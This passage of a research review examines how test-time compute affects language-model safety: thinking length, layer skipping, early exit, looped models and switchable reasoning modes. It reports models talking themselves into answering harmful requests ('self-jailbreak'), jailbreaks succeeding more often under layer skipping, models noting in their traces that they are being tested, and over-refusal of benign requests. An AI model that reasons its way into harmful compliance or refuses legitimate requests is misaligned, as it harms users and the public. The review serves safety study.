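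The measurements that Wei and colleagues present as support for this argument don't count safety judgements, which are what the theorem is about. In the theorem, thinking about the task neither helps nor hurts, so a model could satisfy it with a tiny share of safety text in a very long trace. The StrataSword levels also aren't values of k. If Level 3 requests do have more wrapping than Level 2 requests, the theorem implies that refusing them should take more safety judgements. But the estimated safety text in refused traces fell slightly, from 298 tokens at Level 2 to 272 at Level 3. This hardly refutes the theorem, because keyword tokens are a poor measure of judgements, but it doesn't support it.

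### Running out of tokens in a harmful context

The comparisons so far use different requests, so their wording and tasks may also differ. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, kept the questions fixed and changed what came before them. He placed 100 exchanges of medical advice in Qwen3.5-9B's context, written as though the model had given the advice. In some runs all the advice was correct, and in others 75%, 90% or 100% of it was subtly harmful. He then asked 240 new medical questions and a set of test questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests.

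The model could use up to 8,000 tokens for its thinking and answer combined. If it used them all without answering, Kaplan asked again, up to three times.

| Harmful share of the 100 examples | Test questions left unanswered (of 790) | Medical questions left unanswered (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 26 | 21 |
| 90% | 31 | 36 |
| 100% | 55 | 46 |

The questions were the same in every row, so the harmful examples must have caused the model to run out of tokens. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between trace length and request type. Because the medical questions were ordinary, it also shows that a dangerous context can greatly lengthen thinking about a benign question.

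The model may have used much of its thinking budget on the strange conversation, in which it seemed to have given bad advice a hundred times, rather than on the safety of the question. It mentioned being tested in its traces for 75% of the test questions when all the examples were harmful, and for 39% when all were correct. Without any examples, the figure was between 11% and 15% for the original model and the versions Kaplan had trained on medical advice. Kaplan settled on the word list for this count after seeing the data, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

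Long traces can also have causes unrelated to danger. When Kaplan trained the same model further on 6,000 correct medical answers, it ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the test questions, whereas the original model almost never did. A version trained on harmful answers did so on 40%, a difference Kaplan considers too small to tell the two models apart. The training examples contained no thinking and may have made the model less likely to finish its own.

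The extra thinking brought no measurable gain in safety. The model gave no harmful medical advice after either harmful or correct examples. All these runs had thinking switched on, so they don't test whether a shorter trace would have let the harmful examples influence the answers. With only harmful examples in the context, the extra thinking left 46 medical questions (19%) unanswered, which is no better than a refusal for the person asking. A test that scored only completed answers would have missed these unanswered questions.

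## Early exit and layer skipping: what happens to refusals when computation per token is cut

A model can also save test-time computation by sending each token through fewer layers, without writing less. Designers of such methods try to keep answers on ordinary tasks close to those of the full network, and some largely succeed, but refusals degrade more. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, on harmful requests from a set called WildJailbreak. The model answered 8.33% of them harmfully at full depth and 41.67% with a layer-skipping method called FlexiDepth.

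### How a model leaves layers out

With early exit, the model works out next-token probabilities after intermediate layers as well as after the last one, and stops once the result looks settled. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, call their version CALM. After each layer, the model computes a confidence score c between 0 and 1 for the token it is writing, and exits if

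c(token, layer) ≥ λ

where λ is a threshold. If no layer passes the test, the token goes through the whole network. A token that exits early leaves gaps in the upper layers, where later tokens would look for its hidden states, so CALM copies its last state into them.

Schuster and colleagues tried three scores. The first is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens. The second is the similarity between the hidden states of the current and previous layers, which shows whether the state is still changing. The third comes from a small classifier that predicts whether the full model would choose the same token.

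All three measure confidence in the next token, not the safety of the answer. Suppose that after layer 12 of 32, a model replying to a harmful request gives "Sure" a probability of 0.94 and "I" a probability of 0.03. The gap is 0.91, so with λ at 0.9 the model exits and writes "Sure". The 20 skipped layers might have moved the probability to "I", the start of "I can't help with that".

In CALM, developers choose λ on a sample of prompts to guarantee that, with a probability such as 95%, the average difference between the early-exit text and the full-depth text stays below a tolerance. This protects refusals only on average. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the difference runs from 0 to 1, turning every refusal into a harmful answer adds at most 0.001 to the average, well within a tolerance of 0.05. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts resemble the sample, and attackers have no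 reason to write prompts that do.

*Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) fixes the total computation in advance. At a given layer, a learned router ranks the tokens in the text. The top k, say 25 out of 100, go through the layer and the rest bypass it. Because tokens are ranked against each other, how many layers process a dangerous phrase depends partly on the words around it.

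Mixture-of-Depths is a form of layer skipping. *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers* (2024) found that layer skipping works better than early exit in models that generate text token by token, though simple controllers made poor use of the information in the hidden states.

Developers can also add skipping to a finished model. *LayerRoute* (2026) gives a simple version of the rule, in which h is the hidden state averaged over the text and w and b are numbers learned for each layer:

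run the layer if sigmoid(w · h + b) > 0.5; otherwise pass the hidden states on unchanged

*Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) presents FlexiDepth, which decides separately for each token whether to skip a layer. Tokens that skip a layer go through an adapter, a small network that roughly stands in for it, and the model's original parameters stay unchanged. On Llama-3-8B, FlexiDepth can skip only layers 17 to 32, and it skipped 8 of the model's 32 layers with no loss on benchmarks. Luo and colleagues describe it as using more layers for uncertain or demanding tokens and fewer for repetition and fixed phrases.

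Each layer has an attention part, which draws in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token alone. In *DiffSkip*, the same researchers, Luo, Wang and Yan (2025), found that the two parts tend to change a token by related amounts. Their method therefore uses the change made by attention to decide whether to skip the feed-forward part.

Skipping layers doesn't always make a model faster. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) reports that FlexiDepth ran 89% of layers on 1,000 general instructions but took 1.9% longer per token than the same model forced to run every layer, because routing takes time.

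### Refusals under layer skipping

Li and Harris compared FlexiDepth and DiffSkip with the full model and with SafeDepth, their own skipping method, which they trained to protect refusals. They used a model called WildGuard to judge every answer.

| Test set | Full depth | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmful-response rate* | | | | |
| WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% | 31.25% | 30.21% |
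| HarmBench | 3.77% | 11.95% | 11.95% | 5.72% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% | 45.56% | 25.25% |
| JailbreakBench attacks | 4.50% | 41.00% | 34.50% | 21.00% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.32% | 1.60% | 2.24% | 0.92% |
| *Over-refusal rate* | | | | |
| WildJailbreak, benign | 21.88% | 5.47% | 7.81% | 8.59% |
| XSTest | 4.40% | 12.00% | 12.00% | 4.00% |

Layer skipping weakened refusals most when the request was wrapped in a jailbreak, text designed to get past a model's refusals. FlexiDepth raised the harmful-response rate by 8 percentage points on HarmBench and by 46 on the version with jailbreaks. A developer who tested the faster model only on plainly worded requests would have missed most of the increase.

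Part of the change is a general shift towards answering, since over-refusal on benign WildJailbreak requests fell from 22% to 5%. But FlexiDepth also became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones. Over-refusal almost tripled on XSTest, whose benign requests sound dangerous. Even on WildJailbreak, the sum of the two error rates (refusing benign requests and answering harmful ones) rose from 30% to 47%.

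The DiffSkip figures are less trustworthy. Li and Harris found that 92% of its WildJailbreak answers fell into repetitive loops, whereas Luo and colleagues report that it works well even when generating continuous text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 95% of its answers looped and it used almost the entire 512-token limit, yet it solved 63% of the problems. It apparently reached an answer and then failed to stop, possibly because of a mismatch in how Li and Harris ran it.

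### Reading the request and writing the answer

To find out which skipped computation mattered, Li and Harris forced FlexiDepth to run the layers it would have skipped while it processed the request, while it generated the answer, or both.

| Skipped layers restored | WildJailbreak, harmful | HarmBench, harmful | XSTest, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| While reading | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
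| While answering | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

With all layers restored, the model came close to the original's rates, so the skipping itself caused most of the damage. Restoring layers during reading helped far more on harmful requests than restoring them during the answer. A likely reason is that the model processes the request once and draws on the result for every token it writes, so anything it misses by reading with fewer layers stays missing. CALM avoids this problem because Schuster and colleagues used T5, which has separate networks for reading and writing, and let tokens exit early only in the writing network.

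Processing only the prompt at full depth also made the model refuse far more benign requests, with over-refusal at 27.6%. Generating the answer at full depth as well reduced this to 7.2% without any loss of safety. This suggests that full-depth processing of the prompt produced the refusals, while full-depth generation kept the model from refusing benign requests. However, using full depth for both gives up the compute savings.

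Li and Harris then restored one layer at a time in FlexiDepth, which began this test with a harmful-response rate of 50.0%. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 during reading cut the rate to 21.9%, while restoring layer 23 cut it only to 46.9% and restoring layer 32 made no difference. Restoring layer 18 only during the answer didn't help. They report that restoring some layers made the answers worse, and conclude that safety depends on which layers run, not just on how many.

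The reported rates would all fit a test of only 32 requests, with 16 harmful answers falling to 7 for the best layers and to 15 for layer 23. If the test was that small, the benefit of layers 18 and 20 is probably real, but an increase of one or two harmful answers elsewhere could easily be chance. The evidence that some layers matter much more than others is therefore stronger than the evidence that extra layers can do harm.

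Failure to recognise danger doesn't explain the lost refusals. Li and Harris trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from benign ones using the hidden state of the request's last token. At layer 16, the classifier scored a random harmful request above a random benign one 94.6% of the time. FlexiDepth can't skip anything before layer 17, so this information was available before any skipping began. Of 200 harmful requests, 62 were still classified as harmful at layer 20 but received a harmful answer.

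Skipping a single later layer could turn a refusal into a harmful answer, but this rarely happened. For example, the model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when it used layer 21, but complied when it skipped that layer. When Li and Harris skipped one later layer in cases where the model had refused, 6 refusals became harmful answers and 170 remained refusals. Most of the damage under FlexiDepth presumably comes from skipping several layers together.

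### Where in the network refusal sits

If refusal depended on a few known layers, a developer could protect those and skip others. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for such layers by copying parameters from safety-trained models into matching models without that training and counting the resulting refusals. In their largest test, copying all the feed-forward parameters into a 28-layer model produced 61 refusals on 100 harmful requests, while copying the attention parameters produced 8.

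They then copied feed-forward parameters in blocks of four layers. A search that added the most useful block at each step chose layers 9 to 12 first in all six combinations of model and test set, but the evidence for that choice was sometimes weak. In one combination, no single block produced any refusals, and in another, five blocks tied, so a secondary count of other safe answers settled the choice. On the larger test, copying layers 9 to 12 produced 13 refusals, and copying layers 21 to 24 produced 11.

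FlexiDepth always runs the ninth to twelfth layers and still loses refusals, so even if refusal starts in the middle of the network, later layers have to preserve it. Zong and colleagues' results also suggest that the layers depend on one another. Using six of the seven blocks produced 64 refusals, but adding the last one reduced this to 61 and raised over-refusal from 23% to 33%.

Language models refuse some harmful requests even without safety training. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched such models for the individual feed-forward units that produce these refusals. In each of three models, a set of units containing less than 1% of the parameters was enough to produce refusals, and switching it off almost eliminated them. But repeated searches of the same model found different sets, which overlapped by only 26% on average.

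Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the network contains several versions of refusal. If so, it is odd that removing one version removes refusal altogether, unless the shared quarter includes parts that every version needs. Either way, a developer could not safely assume that refusal is confined to a few layers.

### Training a router on safety

SafeDepth instead uses the resulting answers to learn which layers to run. It leaves the original model unchanged and can skip any of the 32 layers. A skipped layer still computes its keys and values, which are stored so that later tokens can look back at the current one. An adapter supplies the next hidden state. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 67% to under 1% without the keys and values, and to 4% without the adapters.

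Training starts with the adapters alone, which learn to imitate the output of the layers they replace. The router comes next. For each token and layer, it looks at the hidden state, the layer's position, and whether the model is reading or answering, then chooses to run or skip. In the first stage, Li and Harris train router and adapters together to minimise

prediction error + a × difference from the full model + b × average probability of running a layer

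The first term rewards good next-token predictions, the second keeps those predictions close to the full model's, and the third penalises computation. The weights a and b set the balance between these terms, and the loss has no term for safety.

Only the router changes in the second stage. When the first-stage model gives a harmful answer to a harmful request, Li and Harris look for a change of route that would have prevented it. They first switch one layer, from skip to run or from run to skip, for all tokens in the request and regenerate the whole answer. If the new answer is safe, they narrow the search to single tokens at that layer. If no single change works, they try small combinations.

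The router gives each tested change a score S, and training minimises

−log(sum of exp(S) over successful changes ÷ sum of exp(S) over all tested changes)

averaged over requests, plus a term that preserves routes already giving safe and useful answers. Suppose the search tried four changes and one succeeded. With equal scores, the loss is −log(1/4), or about 1.39. Raising the successful change's score by 2 brings it down to about 0.34. The search is expensive because every trial requires a complete answer, but it happens only during training. In use, the router simply applies what it has learned.

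SafeDepth had lower harmful-response rates than FlexiDepth on all five sets. The WildJailbreak result is the least certain. Its rates fit a set of 96 harmful requests, which gives the following counts and approximate 95% intervals:

| Model | Harmful answers | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth | 8 of 96 | 8.33% | 4–16% |
| SafeDepth | 29 of 96 | 30.21% | 22–40% |
| DiffSkip | 30 of 96 | 31.25% | 23–41% |
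| FlexiDepth | 40 of 96 | 41.67% | 32–52% |

SafeDepth and DiffSkip differ by one request. If SafeDepth and FlexiDepth were equally safe, two independent samples of this size would still differ by 11 or more harmful answers about one time in ten. The jailbreak version of HarmBench provides much stronger evidence. Its rates are consistent with 1,600 cases, and SafeDepth cut the harmful-response rate on it from 55% to 25%. SafeDepth was trained on WildJailbreak's training requests but not on HarmBench, so the improvement carried over to attacks from another source.

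SafeDepth is still less safe than the full model. Its harmful-response rate was nearly four times as high on WildJailbreak and almost three times as high on the HarmBench jailbreaks. It also lost more general knowledge than FlexiDepth. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the full model scored 67%, FlexiDepth 66% and SafeDepth 59%. SafeDepth's safety advantage is only over other ways of skipping layers, so a developer who can run the full model has no safety reason to use it.

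### The cost of a whole answer

Li and Harris also counted the matrix multiplication operations each model used to read the request and write the whole answer. These operations make up most of a model's computation. On harmful requests, the full-depth model used the fewest.

| Model | Answer length, WildJailbreak | Operations per request, WildJailbreak | Answer length, GSM8K | Operations per request, GSM8K |
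|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth | 123 tokens | 3.969 trillion | 167 tokens | 3.697 trillion |
| SafeDepth | 252 tokens | 5.340 trillion | 145 tokens | 2.598 trillion |
| FlexiDepth | 358 tokens | 7.072 trillion | 188 tokens | 3.193 trillion |
| DiffSkip | 1,022 tokens | 14.048 trillion | 512 tokens | 6.780 trillion |

The full model mostly refused, and its refusals were short. Suppose a request has 130 tokens and the full model refuses in 123, for a total of 253. A model that uses a quarter less computation per token can process about 337 tokens with the same total computation, which leaves 207 for the answer. If it complies with an answer longer than 207 tokens, it uses more computation than the full model used to refuse.

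Answer length also explains much of SafeDepth's advantage over FlexiDepth. Li and Harris report that SafeDepth used 24.5% less computation than FlexiDepth on WildJailbreak, but its answers were also 30% shorter. On GSM8K it used 18.6% less computation and its answers were 23% shorter. SafeDepth may use only slightly less computation per token, with most of the reduction coming from refusing more often and repeating itself less.

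The extra cost of harmful answers barely affects a developer's total bill. If one request in 1,000 resembled WildJailbreak and the rest resembled GSM8K, SafeDepth would still save about 30% compared with running at full depth. A developer who tracked only costs and ordinary accuracy would see a large saving and a small drop in accuracy, but would not see that refusals had weakened.

### Early exit in looped models

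Depth is especially easy to cut in looped models, which apply the same block of layers several times. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) tested Ouro models, all trained to run four loops. They removed broken or repetitive answers before scoring safety, a precaution that Li and Harris did not take.

| Model | Loops | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful-response rate | Over-refusal rate |
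|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 77.5% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 2 | 69.2% | 20.5% | 6.2% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 80.0% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 2 | 78.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 51.7% | 34.4% | 13.3% |

At half depth, the smaller model kept 89% of its mathematical accuracy, but its harmful-response rate rose more than fivefold. The larger model lost little until it was cut to a single loop. As in Llama, the models could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests. A simple classifier could separate the two almost as well after one loop as after four.

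Ouro also has its own early-exit rule, which uses a small trained component to predict when further loops will stop helping. Azizi and colleagues checked whether this rule gave harmful requests more loops. At the setting that exits earliest, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking used an average of 2.44 loops on harmful requests and 2.40 on harmless ones. The difference never exceeded 0.06 loops across all models and settings.

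So depth did not increase with danger, but that isn't necessarily a mistake, because most of the harmful requests were blunt and therefore easier to judge. A test with unclear and concealed requests would show more about whether requests that are harder to judge get more depth. Azizi and colleagues also measure the refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the over-refusal rate. The exit rule widened this gap in one model, Ouro-1.4B, which had a gap of 0.70 with the eager setting, compared with an estimated 0.47 for a fixed depth using the same computation. In the other two models the exit rule made almost no difference.

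Standard models seemed to behave differently. When Azizi and colleagues removed two of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, it kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its mathematical accuracy. They conclude that such a model loses refusal last. The FlexiDepth results contradict this as a general rule, since Llama with FlexiDepth kept 93% of its GSM8K accuracy but lost many of its refusals. Training probably explains the difference. FlexiDepth's adapters learned to repair ordinary text after a skip but were not trained to repair refusals, whereas Qwen received no repair and its text soon degraded.

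Safety training at varying depths is one remedy. Azizi and colleagues trained Ouro-1.4B to refuse harmful requests, either always at the last loop or at a loop chosen at random for each example. When limited to one loop, both versions gave harmful answers to about 1% of harmful requests. The version trained at the last loop achieved this by refusing 87% of harmless requests too, compared with 59% for random depths and 40% for the original model. At two loops, these rates were 45%, 28% and 15%. Training at random depths worked better than training only at the last loop, but some of the safety still came from refusing more often in general.

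The results on Huginn-0125, a looped model built for about 32 loops, are less encouraging than Azizi and colleagues suggest. They emphasise that random-depth training kept the model's harmful-response rate at or below 4% at every depth. But at one loop, the model trained this way refused harmless requests about as often as harmful ones (a refusal gap of 0.003). From four loops upwards, standard training gave a larger gap at every depth tested, for example 0.45 against 0.38 at four loops.

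A developer can also use early exit only to draft tokens. *LayerSkip* (2024) trains models to predict more accurately from intermediate layers, then uses the deeper layers to check the tokens drafted there. If the check rejects every token the full model would not have chosen, the final text is what the full model would have written, including any refusals. Checking several drafted tokens at once saves time but little computation, because every token that reaches the user has still gone through the whole network.

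## Thinking switched on and off in open-weight models

The open-weight Qwen3 models can answer directly or think first, and in most tests they gave more harmful answers when they thought first. But one study found that thinking made middle-sized Qwen3 models safer. In another, DeepSeek's distilled models became safer both when they did no thinking and when experimenters forced them to think longer than usual.

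### What the switch holds fixed

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one mixes the effect of thinking with every other difference in their training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on SORRY-Bench. The finished Think version gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests and the finished Instruct version to 3.9%, but thinking may not explain the gap. Five other versions, which OLMo's developers trained by reinforcement learning on different kinds of task, ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%, so training data and objectives can evidently change the rate by much more than the difference between Think and Instruct.

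Switching thinking on or off changes the mode while keeping the parameters and the request the same. Comparing the answers can show whether thinking about a request makes the answer safer, but not whether learning to think made the model less safe in both modes.

Developers usually make a switchable model by training it on examples with and without reasoning traces, each marked with a control token. Switching thinking off doesn't stop all reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, gave Qwen3 mathematics and science problems with thinking off, and a judge model found reasoning in the visible text of 92–100% of the answers. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 958 tokens in this mode, compared with 703 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. If the same happens on harmful requests, comparing the two modes understates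 the effect of thinking, because the model still reasons somewhat with thinking off.

Judging only the final answer biases the comparison in favour of thinking, because the model can leave dangerous reasoning in the thinking trace, which the judge doesn't see. With thinking off, any such reasoning appears in the answer.

### Qwen3 in both modes

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, gave 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak requests to three sizes of Qwen3 and used a guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to judge the answers. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes with requests from SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, taking one answer per request. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answers separately from the reasoning traces.

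| Qwen3 model | Study | Harmful-response rate, thinking off | Thinking on | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Latif and colleagues | 47.1% | 52.8% | +5.7 |
| 1.7B | Latif and colleagues | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.1 |
| 4B | Latif and colleagues | 16.4% | 18.9% | +2.5 |
| 8B | Latif and colleagues | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 |
| 8B | Mao and colleagues | 35.4% | 41.4% | +6.0 |
| 14B | Mao and colleagues | 32.3% | 35.6% | +3.3 |
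| 32B | Mao and colleagues | 30.9% | 41.5% | +10.6 |

All seven changes are in the same direction. With 2,000 requests, a difference between two independent samples has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the 14B result is borderline and the 32B result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Latif and colleagues compared the two modes request by request and found significant increases at the three smaller sizes.

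The table shows no steady trend with model size, although Mao and colleagues stress that the largest model had the largest increase. The 8B model appears twice, with increases of 1.7 and 6.0 points. Latif and colleagues ran a compressed version of it, which might explain some of the difference, but the different requests and judges seem more likely causes.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that thinking changed the rate of non-compliance by at most 1.5 points in four models, among them Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Opus 4.6. Thinking did change how Qwen3-32B refused, with bare refusals falling from 18.3% to 8.9% and refusals that gave an ethical reason rising from 75.4% to 82.9%. A judge that looks for stock refusal phrases could score such a change in wording as a change in safety.

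### A benefit in middle sizes

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that thinking can help. Its 1,128 harmful requests are balanced across six subjects and three levels of severity. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 3 for risk and again for how practicable it was, and a list of stock phrases identified refusals. When human annotators compared pairs of texts for risk, GPT-4o agreed with them 98.9% of the time.

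Thinking raised risk in Qwen3-0.6B and in the largest model, which has 235 billion parameters. In middle-sized models, it lowered risk, made answers harder to act on and increased refusals. With thinking on, the average risk score, rescaled to 0–100, was 65 for the 0.6B model, 4 for the 32B and 21 for the 235B.

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to an "always-help" tendency, in which a very capable model treats a malicious goal as a reasonable premise and works on it. That description fits the traces they quote, but the reversal appears in only one model, the 235B. Its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, probably isn't the cause, because Qwen3-30B-A3B is also a mixture-of-experts model and had the lowest risk score in the family. The 235B model may instead have had different safety training.

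They also found that models with greater "intention awareness" gave much less risky answers (a rank correlation of −0.95). This is weaker evidence than it looks because, by their description, the measure covers steering towards safety as well as recognising harmful intent, so it already includes part of the outcome.

### Forcing R1 models to think less or more

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models have no official switch for thinking, but an experimenter can write part of the trace for them. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the default with three alternatives. ZeroThink gave the model an empty thinking block. LessThink filled the block with one short sentence saying the request needed little thought. MoreThink prolonged the trace by budget forcing, sometimes with an added "Wait", until the model had reached a stopping point ten times or written 10,000 tokens.

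They used 310 StrongREJECT requests, which are mostly undisguised, and 250 from WildJailbreak. These are the resulting harmful-response rates, in per cent:

| Model | StrongREJECT: default | Zero | Less | More | WildJailbreak: default | Zero | Less | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 80.8 | 4.8 | 28.8 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 7.2 | 31.6 | 38.8 |
| R1-7B | 63.6 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 57.8 | 50.4 | 10.8 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
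| R1-8B | 53.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 38.7 | 51.2 | 3.2 | 29.2 | 48.0 |
| R1-14B | 57.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 26.8 | 45.2 | 2.4 | 18.8 | 42.4 |
| R1-32B | 49.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 23.6 | 42.8 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 41.2 |
| R1-70B | 44.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.1 | 32.8 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 26.4 |

Every alternative was safer than the default, and no thinking was safest or tied for safest. The LessThink result is surprising because the inserted sentence implies that the model can answer, yet the larger models still responded safely to almost every StrongREJECT request. MoreThink helped considerably on StrongREJECT but much less on WildJailbreak, where four of the six models improved by 1.6 to 3.2 points, or four to eight requests.

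Part of ZeroThink's advantage comes from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues judged the trace and the answer together, so a model with an empty trace had one fewer place to write something harmful. When they scored the two separately across the R1 family, 22.4% of StrongREJECT responses had an unsafe trace and a safe answer, while 36.5% had an unsafe answer. Counting answers alone would therefore remove up to two-fifths of the default's failures on that set, but only about a sixth on WildJailbreak. The gap between ZeroThink and the default would still be very large on both sets.

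### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models with the models they were trained from, and also ran the reasoning models with an empty reasoning trace. This helps separate the safety lost in training from the effect of thinking at test time. GPT-4o judged whether each answer to a harmful request was a refusal. The scores are refusal rates, so higher is safer, and any non-refusal counts against the model.

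| Reasoning model | StrongREJECT: original | Thinking | No thinking | WildJailbreak: original | Thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.2% | 37.3% | 79.8% | 10.7% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.0% | 46.0% | 88.5% | 13.3% | 5.8% | 9.4% |
| s1.1-32B | 95.0% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 13.3% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.6% | 89.2% | 99.2% | 19.5% | 28.3% | 89.1% |

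On StrongREJECT, an empty trace restored 73% of the refusals OpenThinker-7B had lost and 87% of those OpenThinker-32B had lost. Both models could still refuse, but mostly didn't when they thought first. In s1.1-32B, an empty trace restored only about a third, so more of its loss was permanent.

R1-Distill-Llama-70B, by contrast, refused 89% of WildJailbreak requests when given an empty trace, although the Llama model it came from refused only 20%. The high refusal rate therefore can't come only from the original model's tendency to refuse. Perhaps DeepSeek's training data included refusals with empty thinking blocks, so that the empty block itself prompts a refusal. Nobody has tested this explanation here, or run a set of benign requests to see whether the model refuses those too.

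Switching thinking off makes models much less capable. On MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge exam, R1-Distill-Llama-70B fell from 71.6% to 41.2%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen3, refused 11% of WildJailbreak requests with thinking on and 60% with an empty trace, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 72.9% to 48.2%.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested the same Llama pair and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base. GPT-4o was again the judge. The harmful-response rates were:

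| Requests | Llama 3.3 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of safety policies | 47.1% | 54.0% | 61.2% | 48.4% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 72.9% | 77.7% | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 29.6% | 56.8% | 17.8% | 50.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 82.1% | 74.6% | 84.6% | 73.9% |

The reasoning models did worse on technical requests and better on jailbreaks. The jailbreak result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding for the Llama pair, though not with their results for the two 32B models. Zhou and colleagues also found that when both models in a pair answered a request unsafely, the reasoning model gave more detailed help. A harmful-response rate doesn't measure this difference, because it counts vague and thorough harmful answers equally.

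*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary models handled 80% of adversarial requests safely, while distilled models handled only 20% safely. But toxicity on neutral prompts rose only from 17.7% to 20.3% with distillation, and when example conversations encouraged models to reveal personal data, the leak rate fell from 97% to 50%.

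Kini and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning shifts a model's whole distribution of responses, and that nothing in the usual training protects its safety behaviour. The idea is plausible, but their measure of the shift poorly predicts the loss of safety. On neutral toxicity prompts, a distilled model had moved slightly further from the ordinary model than one trained by reinforcement learning, yet distilled models were on average much less toxic (20% against 31%). At least one of the pairs is also mismatched. They compare R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but Jiang and colleagues list Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the distilled model's starting point, so some of the apparent loss of safety may be caution that the starting model never had.

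### Arguing towards compliance, or reconsidering

Mao and colleagues use "self-jailbreak" for cases where a model recognises that a request is harmful and then uses its reasoning to justify answering. They split each reasoning trace into three stages: recognising the risk, analysing it and choosing a response. A language model checked whether the risk had been recognised. Self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1.

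Depending on the model, 57–59% of self-jailbreaks relied on the idea that adding a warning made the answer acceptable. Another 37–41% relied on an innocent interpretation of the request, for example that the user might be a student. The rest involved faulty logic, often about contradictory conditions in the prompt. The labels agreed well with those of two human experts.

These proportions don't show that thinking caused the failures, because self-jailbreak could describe most of the failed traces while causing only a minority of the failures. Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 30.9% of requests with thinking off and 41.5% with thinking on. If thinking never prevented a harmful answer, it caused the 10.6-point difference, or about a quarter of the failures with thinking on. For the 14B model, the same calculation gives less than a tenth. The true shares are higher if thinking prevented some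 harmful answers.

Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. Without a trace (ZeroThink), the model has no unsafe thoughts to follow and relies on what they call its instinct. With a very long trace (MoreThink), it has room to look back at what it has written and change course. Neither explanation covers both results, since self-jailbreak fits only the success of ZeroThink and room to reconsider fits only that of MoreThink. Both could be true if a model normally stops thinking once it has settled on helping. An empty trace would then give it no chance to reason its way into helping, and a prolonged one would sometimes lead it to reconsider.

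In MoreThink, "Wait" encourages doubt as well as lengthening the trace, so the method doesn't isolate the effect of length. A small model forced to write 10,000 tokens may also become incoherent and produce something useless, which a judge would score as safe.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that, on disguised requests, the content of a reasoning trace matters more than its length. They had GPT-4o summarise each trace and made the model answer from the shorter summary. On WildJailbreak, refusal rates changed by less than 4 points in all five models. On StrongREJECT, the two OpenThinker models refused 14 and 19 points more often with the summary, possibly because GPT-4o left out harmful material.

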